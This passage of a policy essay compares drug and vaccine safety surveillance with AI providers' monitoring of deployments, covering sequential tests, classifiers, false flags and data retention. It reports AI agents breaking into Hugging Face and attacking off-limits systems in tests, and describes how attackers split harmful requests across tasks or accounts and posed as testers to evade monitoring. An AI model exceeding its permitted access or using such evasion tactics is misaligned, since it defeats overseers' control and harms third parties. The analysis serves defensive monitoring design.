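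The Vaccine Safety Datalink is older and smaller than Sentinel. CDC, the US public health agency, set it up with a group of health care organisations in 1990, and it now has 13 sites, according to CDC's *About the Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD)*. It uses electronic health records, and each organisation keeps its own data, as in Sentinel.

Both systems are still running, but Sentinel is about to change. HigherGov (2026), which tracks government contracts, lists a "bridge" contract worth up to $31.7 million that could keep the present system going until September 2027. The FDA explains in *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) Reauthorization* (2025), the minutes of its talks with drug companies, that the next version would hold the data centrally and that FDA staff would run the analyses that contractors run now.

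At a later meeting, the FDA counted 784 completed Sentinel analyses since 2016. They contributed to 12 changes to drug labels, four public safety warnings and one product withdrawal, among other decisions. That is a low yield if the only purpose is to find new dangers, but many of the analyses had other purposes, and finding no extra risk can also be useful.

### One harm confirmed and one alarm dismissed

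The Datalink's best-known success came when its weekly monitoring found an excess of seizures with fever among one-year-olds given a combined vaccine against measles, mumps, rubella and chickenpox. Klein and colleagues (2010) then compared children who had the combined vaccine with children who had the same protection in two separate injections on the same day. The combined vaccine doubled the risk of a seizure seven to ten days later, or about one extra seizure for every 2,300 doses. US vaccine advisers had already withdrawn their preference for the combined vaccine after seeing the early results.

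Toddlers often have seizures with fever, so a doctor who saw a seizure a week after a vaccination would have had little reason to report it. The records revealed the harm because they also showed how many seizures to expect.

Sentinel's pilot version dealt with the opposite kind of alarm. After the blood thinner dabigatran went on sale in 2010, the FDA received many reports of serious bleeding. Every blood thinner causes bleeding, and doctors may have been readier to report it for a new drug than for warfarin, which they had prescribed for decades. In the pilot's data, new users of warfarin had bleeding in the gut or skull at 1.8 to 2.6 times the rate of new users of dabigatran (Southworth, Reichman and Unger, 2013, *Dabigatran and Postmarketing Reports of Bleeding*).

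In 2014 the FDA published a larger study of older patients that adjusted more thoroughly for differences between dabigatran and warfarin users. The dabigatran users had fewer strokes and less bleeding in the skull, but more bleeding in the gut. These results supported the pilot's finding that the reports exaggerated the danger, but contradicted its suggestion that there was no extra bleeding of any kind.

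An average over a whole population can also hide harm to some of its members. In 2021, Klein and colleagues published an analysis of 6.2 million people vaccinated against COVID-19 with mRNA vaccines. Across all ages, they found no significant excess of the serious outcomes they tracked, but among people aged 12 to 39 they found about six extra cases of heart inflammation per million doses in the first week after vaccination. Kaiser Permanente, one of the Datalink's partners, writes that the analysis confirmed that the vaccines caused no serious health problems.

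### How early rofecoxib's risk was visible

Rofecoxib, the painkiller that caused heart attacks, was on sale from May 1999 to September 2004. *Early detection of adverse drug events within population-based health networks* (2007) replayed old data from nine health plans to see when an active system would have detected known harms from drugs including rofecoxib. The researchers tested five pairs of a drug and a known harm, plus two negative controls, which are pairs with no known connection. Four of the five known harms produced signals, 13 to 39 months after monitoring began, and neither control did.

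Passing the two control tests is only weak evidence that the method rarely raises false alarms, because a method that raised them for 30% of harmless pairs would still pass both tests about half the time.

Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026), in *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, looked for the same risk in British family doctors' records. They compared 3,218 rofecoxib users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with similar users who had none of these. The risk became statistically clear three years after launch.

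A second method took two years. It compared each patient's last three months before the event with earlier three-month periods for the same patient. Over the whole study, 42% of the final periods involved rofecoxib, against 29% of the earlier ones. Comparing patients only with themselves removes differences between people, such as genes or a long smoking habit. But if a drug is becoming more popular, it will appear more often in later periods even if it is harmless. Moslemzadeh and colleagues acknowledge this, and it may explain part of the early signal, since prescriptions would have been growing fastest just after launch.

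A cruder search, of heart attack admissions alone, would have shown a rise even sooner. Brownstein, Sordo and colleagues (2007), in *The Tell-Tale Heart*, found that these admissions were unusually high at two Boston hospitals eight months after rofecoxib's launch. But the rise could have had many causes, and few people at the time would have had reason to blame a painkiller.

The researchers in all these studies had the advantage of hindsight, because they knew which drug and which harm to examine. The studies also don't show how much an earlier signal would have changed. According to *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases*, the FDA had a warning by June 2000, when it received the results of a trial in which 0.5% of patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, against 0.1% of those on another painkiller, naproxen. The first explanation was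 that naproxen protected the heart. Researchers could have used health records to test that explanation, because the British comparison of patients with themselves does not involve naproxen. The label carried no warning about heart attacks until April 2002, and the drug stayed on sale for another two and a half years.

### Why weekly tests need a higher bar

Active systems test their data repeatedly, which raises the chance of a false alarm. Suppose an investigator runs a weekly test with a 5% chance of a false alarm. If each test used only new data, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 1 − 0.95⁵², or 93%. In practice each test includes all the earlier data, so the results overlap and the chance is lower, but still well above 5%.

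The Datalink uses a method that allows for this. Kulldorff and Silva (2015), in *Continuous Post-Market Sequential Safety Surveillance with Minimum Events to Signal*, give its formula for events that occur at random. If c is the number of harmful events so far and μ is the number expected without any extra risk, the log-likelihood ratio is

c ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

Suppose investigators expected four seizures and found 12. The ratio is 12 × ln 3 − 8, or about 5.2. This is the natural logarithm of 178, and it means that 12 seizures are 178 times as likely if the vaccine triples the risk as they are if it does nothing. (The formula always makes the comparison with the increase that best fits the data, which here is a tripling. If there are fewer events than expected, the method sets the ratio to zero.)

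The investigators raise an alarm if the ratio reaches a critical value, which depends on how long they plan to keep watching, measured in expected events instead of weeks. The critical value is 3.63 if they will stop at 20 expected events and rises to 4.32 if they will continue to 1,000, because a longer watch allows more opportunities for a false alarm. Both values keep the chance of a false alarm over the whole period at 5%, and with either one, 12 seizures when four were expected are enough to raise an alarm.

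The higher threshold delays some real alarms. An investigator who planned to test only once, when the expected number reached four, would need nine seizures to raise an alarm, while one who tests continuously up to 20 expected events would need 11 at that point. In return, continuous testing may catch a large increase long before the expected number reaches four.

Under the basic method, a single event can trigger an alarm if it comes early enough. Kulldorff and Silva recommend setting a minimum of three to six events. This rules out the earliest false alarms, so the critical value for later alarms can be lower. If the true risk is double and monitoring stops at 20 expected events, requiring three events raises the chance of detection from 92.1% to 93.6% and makes the average alarm slightly earlier. A minimum makes no sense for harms so grave that one case should start an investigation.

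### What changes when an AI provider does the counting

An AI provider has one clear advantage over the FDA because it knows the denominator almost immediately. It can count a day's requests the next morning, whereas insurance claims arrive late. When the Sentinel Initiative updated its figures in October 2025, it warned that the data for 2024, and possibly 2023, were probably incomplete.

Take one of the invented deployments from earlier, which handles 10,000 requests a day. If one response in 100,000 is normally harmful, the provider expects 0.1 harmful outputs a day, or four in 40 days. Suppose a model update changes that rate, and the provider plans to watch for up to 200 days and requires at least three events. Kulldorff and Silva's figures give the following results:

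| True harm rate after the update | Chance of an alarm within 200 days | Average wait, if there is an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times the old rate | 49% | 87 days |
| 2 times | 94% | 66 days |
| 3 times | almost 100% | 25 days |
| 10 times | almost 100% | 3 days |

A provider can shorten these waits by pooling deployments that received the same update. With ten similar deployments, the 25-day wait would fall to two and a half days. A single deployer cannot do this because it sees only its own traffic.

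The table assumes that the provider finds every harmful output. If its classifier found only 22% of them, as Bluesky's moderation system did, the expected and observed counts would shrink by the same proportion. The test would still work, but it would take nearly four months instead of 25 days.

A provider also needs a baseline for the number of flags. The obvious one is the same deployment before the change, measured with the same classifier, because retraining a classifier can itself change the number of flags. A negative control, meaning a category that the change should not affect, can also help. If a deployer lifts its self-harm block and flags for both self-harm and hate speech double the same week, the likely cause is a change in the users or the classifier rather than the lifted block.

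A provider is less able than Sentinel to count cases of harm, the numerator of a harm rate, because it usually sees only text, whereas Sentinel can connect a prescription to a hospital admission. Even Sentinel often lacks the information it needs. When the FDA reviewed why Sentinel could not answer certain safety questions, it found that most of the causes were limits of claims data or gaps in methods.

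Monitoring can also get cause and effect backwards. *Signal Detection and Monitoring Based on Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, a review of these methods, describes what happens when doctors prescribe a drug for the first symptoms of an undiagnosed illness. The records show the drug before the illness, so the drug looks like the cause. Conversation logs could similarly make a companion chatbot look like the cause of distress that its users already had when they started using it.

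### Searching conversations without reading them

*Clio*, published by Tamkin, McCain and colleagues at Anthropic in December 2024, describes an early method for searching AI conversations at scale. A language model summarises each conversation, leaving out personal details. Software groups similar summaries, and the model writes a title and description for each group. The system then discards groups that represent too few users and checks the remaining descriptions for private information. Analysts see the topics and their sizes but not the conversations.

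Anthropic used Clio to find a network of automated accounts that were using similar prompts to produce spam meant to raise websites in search results. Each request looked harmless, and the misuse was visible only when the accounts were viewed together. Anthropic also used Clio to check its classifiers. The classifiers had wrongly flagged people who wanted help with their CVs and players who asked about combat in Dungeons & Dragons, and they had missed some harmful translation requests.

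Enforcement removes some of the privacy because a company has to identify the accounts it suspends. Anthropic said it could link the results of safety-related searches to individual accounts, and that it restricted access to a small number of staff. The published study covered users of the company's own chatbot, not the customers of deployers.

Misuse reports from 2025 suggest that providers combine several detection methods. Anthropic's *Detecting and Countering Malicious Uses of Claude*, published that April, credited classifiers, Clio, and a technique related to Clio that summarises summaries. In one case, a business ran more than 100 fake social media personas for political clients, and many of the posts would have looked unremarkable on their own.

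In November 2025 Anthropic described a spying campaign in which attackers, whom it identified as a Chinese state-sponsored group, used its coding tool against about 30 organisations. They split the work into small tasks that seemed innocent and told the model that it was helping a security company test defences. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. It then improved its classifiers to catch similar attacks.

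These cases support the fourth premise, since nobody was likely to report them. But they cannot show how often active monitoring succeeds, because a misuse report lists only what the company caught. Like a database of drug reactions, it lacks the total needed to calculate a rate.

### What a random sample misses

To limit cost or intrusion, a provider might examine only a random sample of requests. Sampling works well for estimating how often a common problem occurs, but it is a poor way to find rare problems.

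If a harm occurs with probability p in each request, the chance that a sample of n requests includes at least one case is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance reaches 95% when n is about 3/p, which is about three million requests for a harm that occurs once per million. A person who spent 30 seconds on each request would need 25,000 hours, or roughly 14 years of full-time work, so a machine would have to do nearly all of the review.

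A 1% sample of the invented platform's 10 million daily requests would reach three million requests in 30 days, and about 300 cases would have occurred by then. A larger platform would reach three million sooner, but still after about 300 cases, because the number of cases by that point depends only on the sampling rate.

Patterns spread across several requests are even harder to find. Suppose someone asks for half of a dangerous procedure in one request and the other half in another. A 1% random sample has a 1 in 100 chance of including each request, so it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of including both. If the attacker splits the procedure across three requests, the chance of including all three is one in a million.

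The provider can improve these odds by sampling accounts instead of requests. If it examines everything from a random 1% of accounts, it has a one in 100 chance of catching both halves. An attacker can defeat this by sending each half from a different account, which returns the chance to one in 10,000. Account sampling is also more intrusive, since it exposes everything the selected customers wrote, including any psychiatric notes.

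### False flags and reviewers' time

Running a classifier on every request avoids the sampling problem, but when harm is rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false flags.

Suppose that 100 of the platform's 10 million daily requests are harmful and that the classifier catches 90 of them. If it also flags 1% of harmless requests, it produces about 100,000 false flags, and only one flag in 1,112 is correct. A reviewer who spends two minutes on each flag can check 240 in an eight-hour day, so the provider would need about 417 reviewers to find the 90 harmful requests.

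| Harmless requests flagged | False flags a day | Flags that are right | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 1 in 1,112 | 417 |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 1 in 112 | 42 |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1 in 12 | 5 |

In 2025 Anthropic tested a filter against help with chemical, biological and similar weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the filter raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, which falls between the first two rows. That is a good result for a filter, but the same rate on this platform would mean 38,000 false flags a day.

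Providers can reduce the work by having a language model check the flags first, as Microsoft does. If this second check kept 95% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones, the provider would need nine reviewers instead of the 417 in the first row. About one in 24 of the remaining flags would be right, and the provider would miss four or five more harmful requests a day. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes. In practice, both might wrongly flag "suicidal thoughts denied", and the second check would then remove fewer false flags.

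Reviewers can measure harm by reading a random sample of the flags, but they cannot stop every case that way. Four people could read about 1,000 flags a day, but if one flag in 1,112 is correct, they would find about one harmful request and miss the other 89. A provider that intends to warn or suspend particular users cannot rely on sampling.

### Harms that nobody thought to look for

Sequential tests and classifiers both need someone to name the harm in advance. Maro describes sequential surveillance as a way to check chosen pairs of product and outcome, so a Datalink team watching for seizures would learn nothing about kidney failure. Similarly, a harm classifier can recognise self-harm because people supplied examples of it, but it will miss a new kind of fraud until someone supplies examples of that too.

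Drug investigators have started to search more broadly, including for harms they did not already suspect. HealthPartners' *Vaccine Safety Datalink (VSD) Team* lists a 2025 study of a respiratory syncytial virus vaccine that combined near-real-time surveillance with tree-based data mining, which scans a large, branching catalogue of diagnoses for unexpected clusters after vaccination. The FDA calls searches for unsuspected harms routine in Sentinel, but as of December 2025 it had run them on only eight products.

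An open search produces more false leads than a narrower one because it makes thousands of comparisons at once. It also finds only what the records contain. Tree-based mining can find an unexpected illness because doctors assign codes to diagnoses, whatever the cause. No comparable set of codes exists for what can go wrong in a conversation.

Clio comes closest to an open search for AI, since it groups conversations without a list of harms. But it protects privacy by discarding small groups, and a new harm appears in few conversations at first. If a harm occurs once in a million conversations, a search of a million will contain about one case, and Clio will drop it before an analyst sees the results.

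## Whether lifting a restriction should bring closer monitoring

If records are still kept after a deployer turns off blocking, monitoring stays at the same level, but some providers want it to increase. OpenAI's policy plan *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026) states the principle as "the more powerful or permissive the capability, the stronger the vetting", and extends it to monitoring, security commitments and limits on use. Helton, in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, compares a similar programme at Anthropic to banking. Banks check every customer's identity, but examine higher-risk customers more closely and keep monitoring them.

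The claim that lifting a restriction should bring closer monitoring needs more support than the claim that monitoring should continue. It holds only if lifting the restriction increases uncertainty, because the provider has less experience of what happens without it, and lets more harmful material reach people who could use it or suffer from it. Whoever receives the exception must also be able to bear the extra duty.

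Lifting the self-harm block on the hospital's transcription tool barely changes exposure, because the psychiatrist and the patient already know what they said. Exposure changes much more when a deployer lifts a block on writing attack code, since the user gets working code.

Finding no cases of a harm in a sample does not show that the harm never occurs. If n uses have produced no cases, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A provider whose reviewers have read 300 randomly chosen unfiltered responses and found nothing dangerous cannot rule out a rate of 1 in 100. After 30,000 such responses, it can rule out anything much above 1 in 10,000. Uncertainty about the rate is therefore greatest when the restriction is first lifted, and it shrinks only if someone reviews the responses.

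### Two routes to an unapproved drug

The FDA normally keeps a drug off the market until trials have shown that it works and is acceptably safe. It makes exceptions through expanded access, which lets a seriously ill patient who cannot join a trial take an unapproved drug. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets patients bypass the FDA to get an unapproved drug if they have a life-threatening illness and have run out of approved treatments. The drug must have passed the first phase of human testing.

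The FDA's regulations and the Act set very different duties:

| | Expanded access | Right to Try |
|---|---|---|
| FDA permission | required | not required |
| Review by an ethics board | required | not required |
| Serious, unexpected reactions that the drug may have caused | the sponsor tells the FDA within 15 days, or 7 if they are fatal or life-threatening | the sponsor lists known serious events in a yearly summary |
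| End of a single patient's treatment | the doctor or sponsor sends the FDA a written summary, including adverse effects | no equivalent |
| Use of a bad outcome when the FDA reviews the drug | allowed | allowed only if it is critical to judging safety or the sponsor asks |

American doctors have no general duty to report reactions to approved drugs. But a doctor who treats a patient with an unapproved drug under the expanded access exception must report reactions to the drug's sponsor, usually the manufacturer. The FDA can also require closer monitoring of a patient who takes the drug for a long time.

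Right to Try involves the same uncertainty but requires much less reporting. The yearly summary is due at the end of March and covers the previous calendar year, so the FDA might not learn of a patient's death in January for almost 15 months, unless another rule required the sponsor to report it sooner.

Supporters of the Act argued that dying patients should not have to wait for a regulator's permission. That argument is reasonable for a risk that patients accept for themselves, but it does not apply to a hacking tool, whose victims never accepted the risk. It is also more an argument against requiring permission than against requiring reports, since a doctor can report a reaction after treatment without delaying anyone's care.

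Expanded access remains by far the more common route despite having heavier reporting duties than Right to Try, which suggests that those duties don't drive many people away. The comparison is imperfect because neither route obliges a company to supply its drug, and a company may prefer to have the FDA involved. The FDA has also made expanded access easier without dropping the reports, by introducing a shorter application form for single patients that it expected to take a doctor 45 minutes instead of 100 hours.

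### Compulsory reports on emergency vaccines

In December 2020 the FDA authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines for emergency use, before full approval. It required vaccinators to report mistakes in giving the vaccine, serious adverse events, cases of a rare inflammatory syndrome, and cases of COVID-19 that led to hospital treatment or death. The reports went to VAERS, the national database for vaccine reactions.

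The trials were large but still left uncertainty. In the main trial of the Pfizer vaccine, about 22,000 people received roughly 44,000 doses. Even if all of them had been under 40, the researchers would have expected only 0.26 extra cases of heart inflammation, based on the excess rate that the Vaccine Safety Datalink later found in that age group.

Vaccinators had to report serious events whether or not they thought the vaccine was responsible. This removed one of the most common excuses for not reporting, uncertainty about the cause, but it also brought many coincidental events into the VAERS database. By mid-June 2021, after about 300 million doses of the two mRNA vaccines, VAERS had processed 340,522 reports, including 4,496 of deaths. About 8,000 Americans die on an ordinary day, so many people would have died of unrelated causes soon after vaccination. Some campaigners nevertheless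 presented the count of reported deaths as a death toll from the vaccines.

An AI provider that watched its unfiltered deployments more closely would create a similar illusion. Suppose filtered and unfiltered deployments both produce 100 harmful outputs per million responses. If the provider finds 20 of them in filtered traffic and 60 in unfiltered traffic, the unfiltered deployments will look three times as dangerous.

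Increasing the monitoring on the day the block comes off would also spoil any comparison of the product before and after. To avoid this, the provider can keep its old measurements unchanged and separately count whatever the extra review finds.

### A symbol that asks for reports

The European Union asks for extra reports on some drugs but does not require doctors to send them. Since 2013, an upside-down black triangle has marked the leaflets of medicines under "additional monitoring". These include drugs with a new active substance, new biological medicines, and drugs that regulators approved on condition that the company supply more data. The triangle usually stays for five years, and the text beside it encourages doctors and patients to report suspected reactions.

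Segec and colleagues (2021) used the EU's EudraVigilance database to compare reporting before and after drugs received this status, and found no clear sign that it increased reporting. This is not very surprising, since the leaflet helps professionals who don't know how to report but gives them no more time and no reason to think their report will matter.

The result is weaker evidence against closer monitoring than against symbols and requests. A provider that lifted a block and added a line to its terms asking the deployer to report problems would probably gain just as little. It would do better to have its own software search the deployment's traffic.

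### Staplers and harms that everyone already knew about

For about two decades, the FDA's alternative summary reporting programme also let manufacturers of certain devices send periodic summaries of well-understood problems instead of a separate report on each. Deaths still needed individual reports. The public could search the individual reports in the MAUDE database but not the summaries.

The programme included surgical staplers, which close wounds and seal tissue inside the body. In March 2019 Jewett, a reporter at Kaiser Health News, revealed that MAUDE, the public database, showed 84 stapler injuries or malfunctions for 2016, while the summaries held nearly 10,000 malfunctions. A surgeon searching MAUDE would have found less than 1% of what the FDA had.

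The FDA published two counts of stapler reports that year, one in a letter to doctors and a fuller one for a panel of advisers:

| | March 2019 letter (reports from January 2011 to March 2018) | May 2019 panel (reports from January 2011 to December 2018, with summaries) |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 366 | 412 |
| Serious injuries | over 9,000 | 11,181 |
| Malfunctions | over 32,000 | 98,404 |
| Total | over 41,000 | 109,997 |

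The later count covers nine more months, which may explain much of the rise in deaths and injuries but cannot explain why malfunctions tripled. The FDA ended the programme in June 2019 and released nearly six million old reports on all kinds of devices. In 2021 it moved staplers for internal use into a higher risk class with stricter requirements.

Surgeons who know that staplers misfire still need reports to learn how often they misfire and whether one brand misfires more than another. The programme was wrongly based on the idea that another report of a familiar problem teaches nobody anything. An AI provider could make the same mistake by not recording flags from an approved deployment because they are expected. The hospital has good reason not to read every self-harm flag on its dictation, but it should still count them daily, because a sudden tripling would mean that the classifier, the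 software or the patients had changed.

### What security researchers give up for fewer blocks

AI companies have applied the stronger claim most fully to computer security, where the same request can come from a defender or a criminal. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* loosens the cyber safeguards for approved customers. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers:

| Tier | Examples of permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users |
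|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | analysing malware, responding to break-ins, confirming that a flaw is real | organisations and individuals | no default limit |
| Red Team Access | authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences, writing attack tools | organisations | up to 75 |
| Specialized Access | authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | organisations | up to 25 |

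Some activities, including extortion and mass destruction of data, stay forbidden in every tier, and Anthropic's biology safeguards do not change. The company warns that approved users may still run into refusals and blocks.

Members must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can watch for misuse. For some models, this clearly increases monitoring. According to *Cyber Safeguards*, a help page for the coding tool Cursor, which offers Claude, Cursor could no longer honour zero data retention for requests to three earlier Opus models once a customer turned off the safeguards on them. It still honoured zero retention for every other request, even in the same conversation, so the extra monitoring covered only requests sent with the safeguards off.

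Anthropic originally retained data from its most capable models whether or not the block was in place. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* set a 30-day retention period from June 2026 that also applied to Claude Fable 5, which has the safeguards in place. Anthropic's reason was that some attacks are visible only across many requests, such as sending hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one will get through. This reason is stronger when the block is removed, because a penetration tester and a criminal hacker may ask for the same code, and only the surrounding requests might show which of them is asking.

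Anthropic has since relaxed its retention rule for security work. An earlier application form, *Cyber Use Case*, excluded organisations with zero data retention. According to *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude*, such a customer could set up a separate workspace with retention turned on. Under the October rules, an organisation that already has a retention exemption for the Fable or Mythos models can join the programme and keep zero data retention on all its models if it uses them only for internal work.

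The programme normally requires that people be able to review automated flags. Amazon's Bedrock does not yet support this, so for now Anthropic admits only Bedrock customers that it has exempted from retention. Anthropic may have good grounds to trust these customers, but it is relying on vetting rather than monitoring.

OpenAI's rules have changed in a similar way. In April 2026, OpenAI warned in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* that customers of its more permissive models might face limits on uses it cannot see, such as those with zero data retention. It was especially concerned about third-party platforms, where it knows less about who is asking and why. OpenAI says that approval under the programme, now part of its Daybreak security products, does not include zero data retention, which customers have to arrange separately.

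Customers that use GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding security flaws, with zero data retention must also set up a system called Private Safety Processing. Earlier safety systems for such customers examined each interaction separately, but this one works across interactions, according to OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). OpenAI thus requires additional monitoring for its most permissive model instead of requiring these customers to let it retain their text.

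### Which change raises the risk

The name of a setting does not reliably indicate how much exposure it adds. OpenAI's Daybreak has two tiers, Blue for general defensive work and Red for authorised attacks and advanced research. *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports a test of how often models completed advanced security requests, such as combining several flaws into one attack. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with its usual safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access, which removed the filters around the model. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which OpenAI had trained to refuse less, completed 95.0%.

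Removing the filter had almost no effect on these requests because the model still refused them. Nearly all of the difference in results came from changing the model. A provider that increased monitoring whenever a filter was turned off, but ignored changes to the model, would watch the wrong customers. However, the test covered only the more dangerous kinds of request, and the filters presumably blocked a good deal of ordinary defensive work that Blue access then allowed.

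The model itself can also be a source of risk, alongside the customer. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while carrying out a task. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test that OpenAI based partly on that incident. The test gives a model a difficult assignment in an environment with other systems that are easy to break into but off limits. GPT-5.6-Cyber attacked something off limits in 5.51% of runs, and GPT-6 Cyber did so in 0.07%. With safety instructions added, GPT-6 Cyber's observed rate was zero.

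The new model is about 79 times better on this measure. A customer that ran 10,000 such tasks without the instructions would still expect about seven violations, though the test is designed to provoke them. Observing zero violations also doesn't mean the rate is zero, as the 3/n rule shows. Even a careful, honest customer could therefore need monitoring, because the model might do more than it was told to. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) accordingly asks partners that test its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to monitor them continuously and stop any run that goes out of bounds.

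Providers can also reduce exposure instead of monitoring more closely. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the riskiest arrangement is letting users prompt the model freely. If a product returns only suggested software repairs, its users have no direct way to ask for an attack. Anthropic applies this reasoning in its Cyber Verification Program. Approved members can apply to serve clients through their own staff or through a defensive product whose users never direct the model, but Anthropic does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI does not allow Daybreak access in any customer-facing product.

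The hospital's tool already works like this, because a psychiatrist can dictate a note but cannot chat with the model. This is another reason to treat the hospital differently from a security firm, even though both have had a block lifted.

### When the duty drives people away

A monitoring duty can deter the customers a provider most wants to keep. A hospital's lawyers may forbid a product because of its retention terms, which won't matter to a criminal with a stolen account. Willing (2026) reports in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* that companies had complained the 30-day retention rule made it hard to use Anthropic's best models with sensitive information. Anthropic responded with plans for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which would let customers hold the data themselves.

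Deployers that leave may move to models on their own machines, where the provider sees nothing. Suppose a provider now finds a share d₀ of harmful outputs and closer monitoring would raise that to d₁. If the deployers that leave account for a share q of the harm, the provider will find (1 − q) × d₁ of the total. It gains only if

q < 1 − d₀/d₁.

If closer monitoring doubles detection from 22% to 44%, the provider detects more harm overall unless deployers responsible for at least half the harm leave. If it raises detection only from 22% to 26%, losing deployers responsible for just over 15% of the harm cancels the gain. A small improvement in monitoring therefore doesn't justify a requirement that many deployers will refuse.

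The calculation assumes that deployers who leave cause as much harm as before. Attackers who had to switch to a weaker model might cause less. But OpenAI does not expect the leading American companies to keep their advantage in cyber capabilities for long, so this reduction in harm should shrink.

### Clozapine and the blood tests

Medicine has a long-running test of this objection in clozapine, an antipsychotic that can help people with schizophrenia when other drugs have failed. In a small share of patients, it causes a severe shortage of neutrophils, white blood cells that fight infection. Several countries withdrew or restricted it after a cluster of deaths in Finland in 1975. When the FDA approved it in 1989, it lifted a restriction in exchange for closer monitoring. Patients had to have regular blood tests, and pharmacists could not supply the drug without a recent result.

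The early results were good. Honigfeld and colleagues (1998) found 382 cases of the most severe form of the blood disorder, and 12 deaths from it, in the manufacturer's registry of 99,502 American patients from 1990 to 1994. Experience before the registry had suggested up to 995 cases and 149 deaths. Those expected figures are rough, but the gap in deaths is too wide to dismiss, and a blood test can detect the disorder before the patient develops an infection.

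Monitoring was also a heavy burden. Patients needed about 39 tests in the first year, weekly for six months and then every two weeks, followed by monthly tests after that. Doctors and pharmacies had to register with a central programme, and doctors had to send it the results. By common estimates, about a third of people with schizophrenia do not respond well to other drugs, yet only about 4% of American patients with the illness receive clozapine.

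In November 2024, a panel of FDA advisers voted 14 to 1 that the reporting requirement was no longer necessary for safe use. The FDA stopped expecting doctors and pharmacies to comply in February 2025 and formally ended the programme that June. It said the risk still existed but that ending the programme should reduce the burden on health care and improve access. It continued to recommend the blood tests on the same schedule.

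This supports the objection only in part. The FDA stopped requiring proof to a central registry that a test had taken place, and left the testing to doctors. The registry also doesn't fully explain why clozapine is used so little. New Zealand requires blood monitoring too, and its doctors prescribe clozapine considerably more often than American doctors do. Clozapine has other serious side effects, and many psychiatrists have little experience with it.

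The American programme was especially burdensome because a missing record could stop the treatment. When a new version of the registry opened in November 2021, many doctors and pharmacists could not get through to it, so a rule meant to monitor an exception again blocked access to clozapine. The FDA told pharmacists that they could supply the drug without the registry's authorisation, because stopping it suddenly is dangerous.

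AI providers can build the same fault into their own programmes. If a Red Team or Specialized customer of Anthropic exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit. An interruption is probably the safer failure for a team that writes attack tools, but a hospital has more to lose from one. If a log fails to upload during a morning clinic, the hospital's transcription tool should keep working while someone repairs the log.

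## Who may store and read the monitoring record

Confidentiality gives a hospital a better reason to refuse monitoring than the burden does. A patient who tells a psychiatrist about suicidal thoughts has agreed to share them with the psychiatrist, and perhaps the hospital, but not with a software company. She might say less if she thought the company's employees could read her words. The fifth premise was that providers and deployers can keep the drawbacks of monitoring acceptable. The loss of confidentiality is the hardest drawback to reduce, because letting outsiders access the note weakens confidentiality even if none of them ever reads it.

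The privacy objection is much stronger against some records than others. A daily total of self-harm flags reveals nothing about any one patient. A flag stored with a patient's identifier suggests that the patient talked about self-harm, and the full note contains everything she said. The privacy arrangements that providers sell mostly remove the text and leave the flags.

### What zero data retention removes

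By default, OpenAI keeps abuse monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people. The logs can contain prompts, responses, and information derived from them, such as classifier results. There are a few exceptions, including OpenAI's speech transcription service, for which it keeps no such log. If the hospital's tool used that service to transcribe speech and then had a language model write the note, only the note-writing step would leave a log.

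Approved customers can keep their text out of these logs in two ways. Modified abuse monitoring removes prompts and responses from the abuse logs but does not affect OpenAI's other storage. Some features need to save text, for instance to let a conversation continue the next day, and one of OpenAI's main interfaces saves responses for 30 days by default. Zero data retention removes the text from the abuse logs and also turns off that saving. If a hospital chose modified abuse monitoring without checking its other settings, OpenAI could still hold a month of its notes.

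Providers keep several kinds of data even under zero data retention. Anthropic states that it still keeps its safety classifiers' results for these customers, and that it may store text to comply with the law or combat misuse. OpenAI's exclusion covers "customer content", and nothing in its terms suggests that it also covers classifier results. Whatever the customer's arrangement, OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse and keeps suspected cases for an employee to review, because US law requires it to report them. Some features are not eligible for zero data retention. OpenAI's Conversations interface, for example, keeps text until someone deletes it.

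A provider can therefore still count flags for a customer that has zero data retention and has turned off blocking, but it cannot find out how many of the flags are correct. In the invented example of 50 unfiltered deployments, a reviewer had to read about 100 flagged responses to learn whether the deployments were dangerous or just had many clinicians as users. With zero data retention, only the deployer could read those responses. OpenAI makes these customers responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, which at least gives the duty to the party that can see the text.

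OpenAI requires customers that want their data stored in Europe to have zero data retention, modified abuse monitoring or one of two newer arrangements. The customers with these arrangements are therefore not a random sample. A European hospital, for example, may be monitored less than an American one because of where its data is stored.

### Google's exemptions

For most models, Google Cloud stores text only after its classifiers detect something suspicious enough to investigate. It may then log the customer's prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees may read the flagged ones. This exposes far less text than logging everything, but the log may lack prompts the customer sent before the detection. It also omits the model's responses, so a reviewer can see that someone asked for attack code but not whether the model wrote it.

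Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement are exempt from this logging by default, and others can apply for an exemption. Large organisations are the most likely to have negotiated such contracts, so the exemption may cover a large share of Google's traffic. The exemption applies to logging, and Google does not say that it also stops the classifiers.

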